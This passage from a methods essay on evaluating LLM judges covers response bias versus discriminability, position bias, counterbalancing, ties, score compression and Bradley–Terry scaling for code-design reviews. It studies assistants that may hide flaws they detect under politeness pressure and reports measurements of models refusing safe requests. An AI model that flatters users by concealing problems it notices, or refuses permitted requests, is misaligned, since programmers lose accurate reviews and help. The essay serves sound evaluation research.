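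*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The average response bias, *c*, was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and the change was in the same direction for all 13 models. The effect on discriminability, *d*′, varied between models.

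The title makes the contrast sound larger than it is. Average *d*′ varied by at least 0.21 (from 2.25 or lower to 2.46 or higher), not much smaller than the 0.25 for *c*. The main difference is that the effect on *c* was consistent. The results for the three strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also rest on only 28–30 requests each.

Some interventions that should affect only a model's caution also affect its sensitivity. In Cacioli's study, instructions to be conservative barely moved the threshold but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both the threshold and sensitivity.

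Training can apparently move the threshold without changing sensitivity. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a dehumidifier in a very dry room. They shifted the internal activity of copies of four models towards saying yes, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The threshold moved in all four models, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any, although the data could not rule out a modest change in two.

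#### A preference for the word "No"

A preference for one answer word can raise *c*, just as reluctance to object can. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, for example asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution.

The same check would work for code. Suppose a model has a *c* of 1.0 when asked "Does this class have a design problem?" and −0.2 when asked "Is this class well designed?", where "No" is the objection. A preference for "No" raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. The average, 0.4, is therefore the model's reluctance to object, and the 0.6 difference between each figure and the average is its preference for "No".

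A threshold measured in one setting may not apply to another. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on their questions did not consistently predict its criterion on four other tests of when to act. Even within a single test, *c* depends on how serious the flaws are, because its zero point lies midway between the base and degraded designs. A judge whose threshold is 1 standard deviation above the average base design has a *c* of 0 when the flaws are serious (*d*′ = 2) and 0.75 when they are mild (*d*′ = 0.5). It flags 16% of base designs in both cases, so it has not become more lenient. If the severity of the flaws varies, *F* is the safer guide to whether the threshold has moved.

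### Why *d*′ is not a pure measure of ability

*d*′ measures how well an assistant's answers separate degraded designs from base designs, so a low value shows only that the answers separate them poorly when the assistant is asked this way. Asking GPT-4.1 for its reasons before its verdict raised its *d*′ on the hardware pairs from 1.89 to 2.22.

A model may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and they separated human from AI texts well in every model, while many of the models' answers were near chance. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered the *d*′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. But classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well as those trained on internal activity, so it is debatable how much information the models' activity held beyond word frequencies.

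Politeness can also lower *d*′ if it doesn't work like a threshold. Suppose an assistant notices problems in 60% of degraded designs and 4% of base designs, which gives a *d*′ of 2.0, but mentions only half of them, chosen at random. Its hit rate is then 30% and its false-alarm rate 2%, the same as the mild assistant's. The *d*′ calculated from these rates is 1.53, which understates the assistant's ability to notice problems. In a forced choice that left no way to stay silent, it would be right about 92% of the time, compared with the 86% predicted from its yes-or-no answers.

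## How is the order of presentation kept from deciding the result?

A forced choice has to present one design before the other, and many models have a position bias, meaning they tend to favour one position regardless of which design is in it. A judge that always picks the first design scores 100% if the base design always comes first and 0% if it always comes second.

Models differ a lot in how strongly they favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare text summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting answers in 908 cases, picking whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 conflicts and favoured the second position much less strongly, picking it in 68 cases and the first in 38.

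A model's position bias can also change direction with the task. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the source of the pairs used in *Bias in the Loop*, found that swapping the order changed judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct answer first when judging newly written code, but with the correct answer second when judging repairs. An experimenter therefore can't measure a model's bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

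Order seems to matter most when the evidence is weak. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B's usable verdicts on easy code-writing tasks were right 91% of the time with the correct program first and 92% with it second. On hard tasks, the figures were 40% and 52%. If the same is true of judging design, pairs with mild flaws need the most protection from order effects.

### Random order or both orders

The simplest remedy is to show each pair once and toss a coin for the order. The base design then comes first about half the time, so a lean toward one position helps the judge's accuracy about as often as it hurts. The experimenter can estimate the lean by comparing results on the pairs that had the base design first with results on the rest, but can't tell from a single verdict whether the judge chose the design or the position.

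The coin tosses also add noise. The judge that always picks the first design has an expected score of 50% over 100 pairs, but its actual score is the percentage of pairs in which the coin put the base design first. That score would be 40% or less, or 60% or more, in about one experiment in 18.

Counterbalancing, which means showing every pair in both orders in separate conversations, removes this noise. A judge that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50% every time. The experimenter also learns which verdicts depended on the order. This doubles the number of prompts, but a matched pair usually takes far more work to build than to show.

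Random order may be enough for an experimenter who needs only an average. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied order effects in scoring rubrics, recommends random shuffling when the only aim is a better correlation with human scores. Random order is less safe for individual decisions, because even the least biased judge in that study chose a different best answer for 21–38% of prompts when a balanced order replaced a fixed one.

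### Three accuracies from the same 100 pairs

Suppose a judge sees 100 matched pairs in both orders and has to choose each time:

| What the judge chose | Pairs | Better design first | Better design second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better design both times | 55 | Right | Right |
| The worse design both times | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Whatever came first | 30 | Right | Wrong |
| Whatever came second | 5 | Wrong | Right |

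The judge is right 85 times when the better design comes first and 60 times when it comes second. The experimenter can calculate three different accuracies from these results. The last two columns show what a judge that guesses and one that always picks the first design would score.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Guessing | Always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on consistent pairs | 55 / 65 | 85% | 50% | Undefined |
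| Accuracy with reversals as errors | 55 / 100 | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Mean accuracy over trials | 145 / 200 | 72.5% | 50% | 50% |

Mean accuracy predicts how often a programmer who asks once, with the designs in arbitrary order, will get the right answer. Accuracy on consistent pairs is the relevant figure for a programmer who asks in both orders and ignores the judge when its answers conflict. It needs to appear with the share of pairs it covers, here 65%, because a judge could score 100% by being consistent on one easy pair. Counting reversals as errors measures how often the judge picks the better design in both orders. Here that is 55%, compared with 25% for a judge that guesses each time.

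If the experimenter had shown each of these pairs once, in random order, the judge would have been right on 55 of them and on about half of the 35 whose verdict depends on order. Its score would usually have fallen between 67% and 78%, depending only on the random order.

A judge may reverse its choice when the order is swapped because of position bias or because its choices vary at random. Random reversals favor the first and second positions about equally, so a split of 30 to 5 suggests position bias and a split of 18 to 17 does not. Repeating some pairs in the same order measures the random variation directly.

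Averaging over both orders can't recover ability hidden by a judge's strong preference for one position. In the additive model, suppose the flaw lowers a design's score by 3 points but being shown first raises it by 5. The judge is right almost every time when the base design comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. Its mean accuracy is 54%, but would be 98% without the position preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalysed choices between texts, found that position decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

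For a moderate lean, the experimenter can convert the two accuracies to standard deviations with the *z* function from signal detection theory, then average them. For the 100 pairs, *z*(85%) is 1.04 and *z*(60%) is 0.25. Their average corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, slightly above the 72.5% from averaging the percentages.

### How often TRACE's judges changed their minds

Mittal and colleagues, who compared models' choices with developers', showed each pair in both orders and published two accuracies. One leaves out the pairs on which the model's choice changed with the order. The other, "overall accuracy", isn't precisely defined, but the published values show how they calculated it. For code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.14% on consistent pairs and 55.60% overall. Both percentages correspond to 278 correct answers, the first out of 408 consistent pairs and the second out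 of all 500 pairs. The overall figure therefore counts reversals as errors, and apparently unusable answers too. Most of the other figures fit the same rule.

In each cell below, the first percentage covers consistent pairs only, and the second counts reversals as errors.

| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 / 54.2 | 53.4 / 40.8 | 62.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 / 51.4 | 53.8 / 41.6 | 65.6 / 57.6 |
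| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| o3-mini | 57.5 / 46.6 | 53.2 / 36.6 | 66.3 / 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 / 38.6 | 54.1 / 34.6 | 63.6 / 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 / 41.0 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 27.8 |
| Skywork Critic | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 |
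| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 59.0 / 37.7 | 51.8 / 31.6 | 63.8 / 19.0 |
| Prometheus 2 | 53.6 / 29.6 | 52.2 / 26.0 | 58.8 / 25.4 |

(An appendix gives lower figures for GPT-5 mini, so its row is less certain.)

Dividing the lower accuracy by the higher one gives the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. GPT-5 was consistent on 86% of completions, 76% of edits and 83% of chats, while Llama 3.1 70B was consistent on only 42% of chats. The paper reports a gap of 8–24 points between the two accuracies for general-purpose models, but Llama's gap on chats is 39. The last four judges in the table were trained specifically for judging but were generally no more consistent than the others.

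GPT-5 may not have done worse than guessing on edits, despite its score of 40.8%. If all its inconsistent pairs were reversals, its mean accuracy was about 53%, which is still poor.

Some users may accept the first completion without reading the other, so Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the user had chosen the second. Without the swap, a judge that always picked the second completion would have scored 100%. Every judge was also told in its prompt to avoid position bias, but the instruction evidently wasn't enough.

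### Showing the same design twice

Showing a judge two copies of the same design directly tests for position bias. The code is identical, so a consistent preference for one copy must come from its position or label. If the judge may answer "tie", any other answer is a preference with no basis in the code.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. (Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness.) The original version, released in June, reported that Llama 3.1 8B preferred one of two identical answers in 67% of trials. A later revision separated blank answers from real text and showed that all 80 of those preferences came from blank answers. The model called a tie on all 40 trials with real text.

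The revision added larger tests. On 102 tasks, two Qwen models never preferred one copy of an answer over the other, and gpt-oss-120b did so twice under neutral instructions. On code, three models rated all 96 pairs of identical functions as ties, though the true rate of preferring one copy could still be as high as about 3%. The models also rated as ties 96 pairs of functions that did the same thing but were written differently. Those ties were correct because the models had been instructed to judge correctness and ignore style. A test that uses matched pairs therefore has to instruct the models to judge design.

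A judge can pass the identical-pair test and still have a strong position bias. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on every pair of identical texts, but when it compared 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons of identical answers, but order affected its choices when only one of the two answers displayed citations.

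A placebo variant is a better control than duplicate text, likely because a model can recognise duplicates without judging their quality. The experimenter should check how often the judge picks whichever design comes first, as well as how often it picks the base design. As *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) notes about AI shopping agents, an agent that always chooses the first product will still pick each product half the time when the order is balanced.

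### Should the judge be able to call a tie?

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) argues for a "no preference" option because forcing a choice between equally good answers adds noise. But models may seldom choose that option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could call a tie but did so in only 3.9% of comparisons.

But a judge can also call a tie to avoid criticising either design, and how often it does so depends on the instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen tested this on pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion, where one answer left out a step of the supporting evidence. With a plain request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer every time. When the prompt told it to put correctness first and use completeness only as a tiebreaker, it chose the more complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise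 called a tie. When the prompt required a tie for any two answers with the same correct conclusion, that rate fell to 11%. The same wording can affect two judges very differently. GPT-5.5 still chose the more complete answer 99% of the time under the tiebreaker instruction, but only 2% of the time under the strictest one.

Telling a model to be cautious can also prevent mistakes. When Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to choose an answer only if it had a material advantage, its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 out of 204. Its correct choices also fell, from 168 to 120, and its ties rose from 1 to 67.

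The experimenter must then decide how to count ties. If a judge picks the better design in 50 of 100 trials, the worse one in 20 and neither in 30, its accuracy is 71% without the ties, 65% if each tie counts as half a correct answer and 50% if each counts as an error. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in human comparisons of chatbots were most common when the chatbots were closely matched. Leaving ties out can therefore remove the hardest pairs and make a judge look better than it is.

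Forbidding ties seems better for the main test, because the aim is to learn whether the judge can detect a flaw that it might be reluctant to mention. Showing both orders makes it less likely that a forced guess will be mistaken for a preference, because a judge with no real preference will tend to reverse its choice or split its choices evenly. A separate run that allows ties can show how often the judge would have declined to choose.

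### Labels, file names and authors

Neutral labels don't remove position bias. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of four answers 9% of the time, whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced letters with arbitrary codes in a test of image judging, and a Qwen model still picked the first image in 52% of calls, compared with the 28% expected by chance.

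Labels can also bias the choice. *Maya a1* (2026) gave a model identical options with letters assigned to positions at random, and the model preferred some letters as well as some positions. If the design shown first is always labelled "A", showing each pair in both orders balances letter and position together. The experimenter needs to vary them separately only to find out which one causes the bias.

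File names need the same treatment, because names like `order_processor_old.py` and `order_processor_v2.py` imply that one version improves on the other. Both files can instead be called `order_processor.py` and kept in folders with random names, which are swapped between the two designs.

When a forced choice also names authors, the author can become tied to a place or a design. Four prompts for each pair prevent this:

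| Design shown first | Its author | Design shown second | Its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The user | Degraded | A colleague |
| Base | A colleague | Degraded | The user |
| Degraded | The user | Base | A colleague |
| Degraded | A colleague | Base | The user |

Across the four prompts, each design appears equally often in each position and under each author's name, so the experimenter can estimate the effects of design, position and authorship separately.

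The experimenter also has to mix the attribution conditions within each batch, as with the two versions of a design. Otherwise, drift between batches would look like an effect of authorship.

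## Why do absolute scores bunch together, and what does forced choice recover?

Absolute ratings avoid position bias because the judge sees only one design at a time. But the ratings often bunch in a narrow band, so designs of unequal quality get equal scores. This is called score compression, and it can make an assistant that detects a flaw look like one that misses it.

*CodeJudgeBench* measured how often this happens with code. Ten open models separately scored the correct and faulty programs in each pair from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 37–60% of pairs tied. A working program and a faulty one should get very different scores, so ties may be even more common when both programs work and one is less well designed.

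### Where the ties come from

Leniency is one cause, because a generous judge gives most answers scores near the top of the scale. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues found this pattern outside code in *Before the Action* (July 2026). Across 988 cases in six fields, they gave 15 models incomplete evidence, such as fragments of server logs, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. A judge model then scored the hypotheses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as insight and grounding in the evidence. In the three scientific fields, 95–98% of the ratings were 4 or more, and in every field the 15 models' average scores were within one point of each other.

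The same judge told the models apart easily when it compared two sets of hypotheses directly. The best model won 71% of its comparisons and the worst 9%. Human experts who judged 1,500 comparisons ranked the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98), so people could also see differences that the ratings didn't show. Agreement with the experts was much weaker in biomedicine. The high ratings alone don't prove that the judge was lenient, since all the hypotheses might have been good.

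Zhong and colleagues also report that comparisons spread the models out 430 to 725 times as much as ratings did. The win rates are better evidence, because this ratio divides points on one scale by points on another and so depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

Coarse scales are another cause, because rounding erases small differences. Even a fine scale can become coarse if the judge uses few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 of the 101 possible values, roughly what rounding to the nearest five would produce. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, while the reference scores supplied with the data tied only 16% of the time.

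The remaining cause is the lack of a reference design. Nobody has defined what an 8 out of 10 looks like for a payment class, so a judge that sees one class alone has to supply its own standard. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes its ties mainly to this lack of direct comparison, but they could also occur simply because the model finds no bug in either program and gives both the same score.

### Two designs that both get 8

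Suppose an assistant rates two versions of `OrderProcessor`, the sound base design and a mild variant that also formats invoices. It reports only whole numbers, but before rounding, its scores average 8.3 for the base design and 7.7 for the variant. The unrounded score for each design has a standard deviation of 0.2 across conversations, much smaller than in the earlier examples.

| Question | Base design rated or chosen as better | Tie | Variant rated or chosen as better |
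|---|---|---|---|
| Score each design out of 10 | 29% | 71% | Almost never |
| Which design is better? | 98% | Not allowed | 2% |

The assistant usually gives both designs an 8. An experimenter who saw one such pair of scores would conclude that the assistant had missed the extra responsibility. But when forced to choose, the assistant picks the base design almost every time, even though it is equally polite in both cases.

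Asking for scores many times would help a little. The base design would sometimes get 9 and the variant sometimes 7, so their averages would settle at about 8.16 and 7.84. These averages put the designs in the right order but show only about half the true gap. If the assistant's assessments never varied, it would give both designs 8 every time, so repetition would not reveal the difference.

### From choices to a scale

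Comparisons can also show how far apart designs are. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model for judgements such as which of two weights feels heavier. Each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks the item with the stronger impression. In the simplest case the impressions are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, which gives

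*P*(1 beats 2) = Φ((*q*₁ − *q*₂) / (*σ*√2))

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average impressions of the two designs, *σ* is the standard deviation of each impression, and Φ is the same function as before. The 98% in the example above is Φ(0.6 / 0.28). Signal detection theory gives the same formula for forced choice, where *d*′ is the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂ in units of *σ*.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 that needs only simple arithmetic. Each design has a positive strength, *π*, and

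*P*(1 beats 2) = *π*₁ / (*π*₁ + *π*₂)

Taking logarithms turns this into a difference, as in Thurstone's model:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ln *π*₁ − ln *π*₂

For example, a judge might compare the base design, the mild variant with invoices, and a severe variant that also sends e-mails and calculates discounts. If it prefers the base design to the mild variant 75% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1. If it prefers the mild variant to the severe one 80% of the time, those two strengths are in the ratio 4 to 1. The three strengths are therefore 12, 4 and 1, and the model predicts that the base design will beat the severe variant in 12 of 13 comparisons, or 92%.

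The experimenter can test that prediction. If the judge chose the base design over the severe variant only 70% of the time, a single scale of quality would not describe its choices. The judge might be reacting to extra responsibilities in one comparison and to length in another.

An extension by Roger Davidson, which Zhong and colleagues used, allows ties:

*P*(tie) = *ν*√(*π*₁*π*₂) / (*π*₁ + *π*₂ + *ν*√(*π*₁*π*₂))

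The parameter *ν* measures how readily the judge calls a tie. With *ν* = 1, the judge calls a tie a third of the time when two designs are equally strong, and 21% of the time when their strengths are 12 and 1.

The Bradley–Terry model can also rate how difficult each test pair is. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treated each judge as a player and each pair of conversations, one of which contained a planted flaw, as its opponent. A judge won by identifying the flaw correctly, so a pair that strong judges got wrong received a high difficulty rating. When people checked the pairs with the highest ratings, they found many of the labels unreliable. In a test of design judgement, a pair that every good judge gets wrong is likewise worth rechecking, because the "degraded" variant may not be worse.

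### How much comparison recovers

*CodeJudgeBench* also asked judges which program was correct, showing each pair in both orders and not allowing ties. For five of the ten models, it published both scores and choices for what appear to be the same 1,011 pairs. In the next-to-last column, each tie counts as half a correct answer, the average result of a random guess.

| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Faulty program scored higher | Same score | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy of forced choice |
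|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 9.7% | 51.6% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 75.5% |

Forced choice improved accuracy by 5 to 11 points. If QwQ-32B's choices matched its scores wherever the scores differed, it must have been right on about 63% of the pairs it had tied, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So it probably couldn't tell which design was better in many of those pairs.

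The forced-choice prompt also required each judge to write its own solution first. If the scoring prompt did not require this, some of the gain could come from the judge having its own solution to compare with.

Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores with its direct comparisons on 7,000 pairs of chat answers. The separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and the direct comparisons 3.9%. With ties counted as half correct, accuracy was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparison. In the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66% for small differences to 94% for large ones. Even without pressure to be kind, GPT-5 had given identical scores to answers it could usually tell apart.

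Such ties matter when a program uses the scores to choose among several answers. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from differences between prompts, some of which produced better answers in general. Among four answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the highest-scoring answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. Programmers face the same problem when they use ratings to choose between two designs for one class, because a rater that correctly gives payment classes higher scores than film catalogues may still be unable to tell which of two payment class designs is better.

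#### Why more questions don't always help

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026) divided the variation in scores into parts due to the system, the question, the judge and combinations of these. Nine judge models scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) on a scale from 0 to 5, and scored each answer three times. The study analysed 350,000 judgements.

The combination of system and judge matters most. A judge that gives every system an extra point does no harm to the ranking, but a judge with its own favourites does, and asking more questions doesn't remove the favouritism. Reliability here is the share of variation in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With a single judge and unlimited questions, it can't exceed

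*V*(system) / (*V*(system) + *V*(system × judge))

where *V*(system) is the variance between systems and *V*(system × judge) is the variance due to judges' favourites.

With all nine judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, this ceiling ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of questions. With only the six current models, it rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. When four judges instead compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the ceiling was 0.986.

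The comparison figure comes from only 11 systems, including models from 2023 that were easy to beat. Without those older models, the ceiling was still at least 0.95, but the lower end of the uncertainty range was 0.82. Comparison also introduced a position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system did so by 25 points.

This analysis applies only indirectly to a test of one assistant's judgement, because Anand wanted to rank the systems and treated each judge's peculiarities as a nuisance. An experimenter testing an assistant wants to measure those peculiarities. The result is still a reason not to use one assistant's ratings as the standard of quality for a set of designs.

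None of these four studies planted a design flaw in a working program. Landesberg's and Anand's are not specifically about code, Zhong and colleagues studied hypotheses, and *CodeJudgeBench* concerns only whether code works.

### When comparison does worse

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, reached the opposite conclusion about code and recommended individual scores. They collected 450 answers to tasks that involved translating code between languages, writing code or summarising it. Two people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Several judge models scored the answers individually and compared them in pairs.

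GPT-4o's individual scores correlated with human scores at 0.79 for translation and 0.57 for code writing. Its comparisons were right 57.3% of the time for translation, 49.3% for code writing and 25.0% for summaries. The best method reached 65.3% accuracy, on translation.

Judges in these comparisons could answer "first", "second" or "draw", so the choice was not forced and guessing would be right a third of the time. The correct answer was a draw whenever the average human scores differed by less than half a point, which was true of about a third of the pairs. A judge that always named the better answer and never called a draw would have scored only about 67%. GPT-4o's accuracy on translation looks reasonable against that limit. Its accuracy on summaries is still poor, but its individual scores for summaries were poor too, with a correlation of only 0.23.

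The study also reports that verdicts were unstable when the answers changed places, with GPT-4o choosing the same answer in both orders on only 13.3% of translation pairs. But the published numbers are inconsistent. The method that was right 65.3% of the time over both orders must have chosen the right answer both times on at least 30.6% of pairs (2 × 65.3% − 100%), yet its reported agreement is only 21.3%. Perhaps the calculation counted repeated labels, such as "first" both times, in which case low agreement would be a good sign. That would explain why Llama 2, whose accuracy was close to guessing, had the highest agreement, at 79%. These figures are not good evidence of instability, though other studies have shown that order matters.

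*CodeJudgeBench* suggests that order effects can make forced choice less reliable. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs. A harder test required a judge to choose a correct program over every faulty one in a set. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-14B passed 37% of these tests and AceReason passed 30%, probably because AceReason had a stronger position bias.

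More comparisons don't guarantee better decisions either. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair of answers in sets of four. Under a strict accounting of cost, both chose worse answers than they had by scoring. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement with individual scores alone, so scores don't always bunch together severely.

#### Small preferences become large ones

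A forced choice can magnify a trivial preference for the same reason it can reveal a slight flaw. Suppose the steady judge in the worked example sees two equally good designs, one with slightly friendlier comments. Its assessments average 8.15 for that design and 7.85 for the other. The whole-number scores tie 92% of the time, which is the right result. In a forced choice, the judge picks the design with friendlier comments 86% of the time.

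*The Comparative Trap*, a paper by Jeong and others that Landesberg cites, reports that comparisons can amplify language models' biases. This risk is greatest when the designs are nearly equal, because little besides bias can then decide the choice. A high forced-choice score is convincing only if the same judge splits its choices evenly between base designs and placebo variants.

#### Both designs may be bad

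A forced choice always produces a winner, so if both designs contain a card service created inside the class, the judge can say only which one is less bad. In the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the probabilities, so the choices fit a collection of excellent designs as well as a collection of terrible ones. For the same reason, a judge's leniency toward all the designs doesn't affect the choices.

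An experimenter can partly repair this by adding a design of known quality. Zhong and colleagues entered hypotheses from the original expert documents as an anonymous competitor. Only three of the 15 models ranked above it on average, which the models' order alone would not have shown. For code, developers could agree on a class that is just good enough to accept. If an assistant prefers that class to both members of a pair, it has judged both to be below the standard.

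### Remedies for compressed ratings

A finer scale may do little to prevent bunching, since GPT-5's scores were concentrated on 20 of the 101 available values. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a finer scale on general pairs of answers in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. When they replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs that GPT-4o scored as ties rose from 17% to 20%. For a small Llama model, it fell from 35% to 24%.

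Averaging over the model's score probabilities, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did for research papers, worked better. Two designs can share the same most likely score and still differ:

| Design | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base design | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |
| Degraded variant | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |

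Using the average score instead of the most likely score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 2,985 pairs from 84.0% to 88.0%. When the most likely scores were tied, the average was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. A finer scale did help when combined with averaging. Rounding the average to a whole number produced ties on 3% of pairs on the 99-point scale, compared with 16% on the 9-point scale.

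The method works best when the model gives its score immediately. When the model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were more concentrated, so averaging helped less. Removing the reasoning raised the small Llama model's accuracy with averages from 72.7% to 79.3%, but hardly changed GPT-4o's. Asking for reasons first can still improve a judge's verdicts in other ways, as it did for GPT-4.1 on hardware code, so an experimenter should try both.

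If an assistant doesn't provide these probabilities, averaging scores from repeated conversations can replace them only if the scores vary, and in Simões and Venson's experiment they often didn't. Caching can also hide variation. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of the first answer, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

#### Rubrics with anchors

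An anchored rubric describes what each score means. Wang, Guo and colleagues used one to rate summaries of code. For readability, a 5 meant extremely clear and well structured, a 3 meant understandable with some awkward phrasing, and a 1 meant very confusing. A rubric for `OrderProcessor` could reserve 9 and 10 for classes with one responsibility, give 6 to 8 to classes with a second, closely related responsibility, and define the lower scores in the same way. This widens the range of scores and makes generous scoring harder.

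If the rubric describes the flaw, the judge also knows what to look for. Marking down the variant then means confirming the flaw, which is easier than finding it in an open review. Anchors that describe consequences reveal less about the flaw. For example, a 5 could mean "I would ask for changes before accepting this", without mentioning responsibilities.

Anand's results suggest that the scoring instructions can matter more than the number of judges. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with Anand's general 0–5 rubric, but only 3 with the prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers (available for some questions) from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. All three changed at once, so the improvement may come more from the reference answers than from the longer scale.

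A rubric works better when a judge uses it to compare programs than to score them separately. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,785 choices that people had made between two pieces of code, where more than correctness mattered. A single model asked for its overall preference matched the human answer, which could be a tie, 60.4% of the time. When the model listed criteria and scored each program separately on them, accuracy fell to 55.0%. When it compared the programs on each criterion instead, accuracy was 61.8%, so comparison made a larger difference than the criteria did. The tasks included web pages and games, so appearance probably influenced many of the choices, but of these studies, this one comes closest to testing judgments of design quality.

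### What each format shows

A forced choice measures discrimination, meaning whether the judge can tell the designs apart when both are in view. It reveals little about candour, because the question leaves no way to stay silent. Absolute ratings and open reviews leave that choice to the assistant, so they can show whether it reports a difference that it is able to detect. Running both formats, and repeating the ratings under politeness pressure, separates several explanations:

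| Forced choice | Scores under a neutral request | Scores under pressure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | Equal | Equal | No sign that the assistant detects the flaw |
| Correct | Equal | Equal | Score compression, or a flaw that it notices only beside the base design |
| Correct | Different | Equal | Pressure hides a difference that the assistant otherwise reports |
| Correct | Different | Different, but both higher | Good discrimination with inflated scores |
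| At chance | Different | Different | Position bias, or confusion caused by seeing both designs |

The second row is the easiest to misread as flattery, and the score probabilities can help explain it. If the average score is lower for the degraded variant, the assistant responded to the flaw even without a comparison, but rounding hid the difference. If the averages are also equal, the assistant probably needed to see the base design to notice the flaw. A programmer who submits one class for review gives the assistant nothing to compare it with, so a perfect forced-choice score would be little evidence of how useful that review will be.

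The third row also needs a check, because equal scores of 10 under pressure may mean only that the assistant had no higher score to give. The experimenter can repeat the test with a question whose answer has no upper limit, such as how many hours of rework the class needs before a colleague takes it over. An assistant that gives both versions a 10 but estimates three more hours of rework for the degraded one has still reported the difference.

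## Does the verdict agree with the flaws the review names?

If an assistant gives the degraded `OrderProcessor` 8 out of 10, it may have missed the planted flaw, or it may have described the flaw and given an 8 anyway. A free-form review includes the assistant's reasons as well as its verdict, so the experimenter, who knows what the flaw is, can tell which happened by checking whether the review mentions it.

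### Coding the reviews

Two or more people, called coders, read each review separately with a description of the planted flaw beside them. They record three things:

- whether the review names the planted flaw
- how serious the review makes it sound (trivial, worth fixing or a reason to reject the class)
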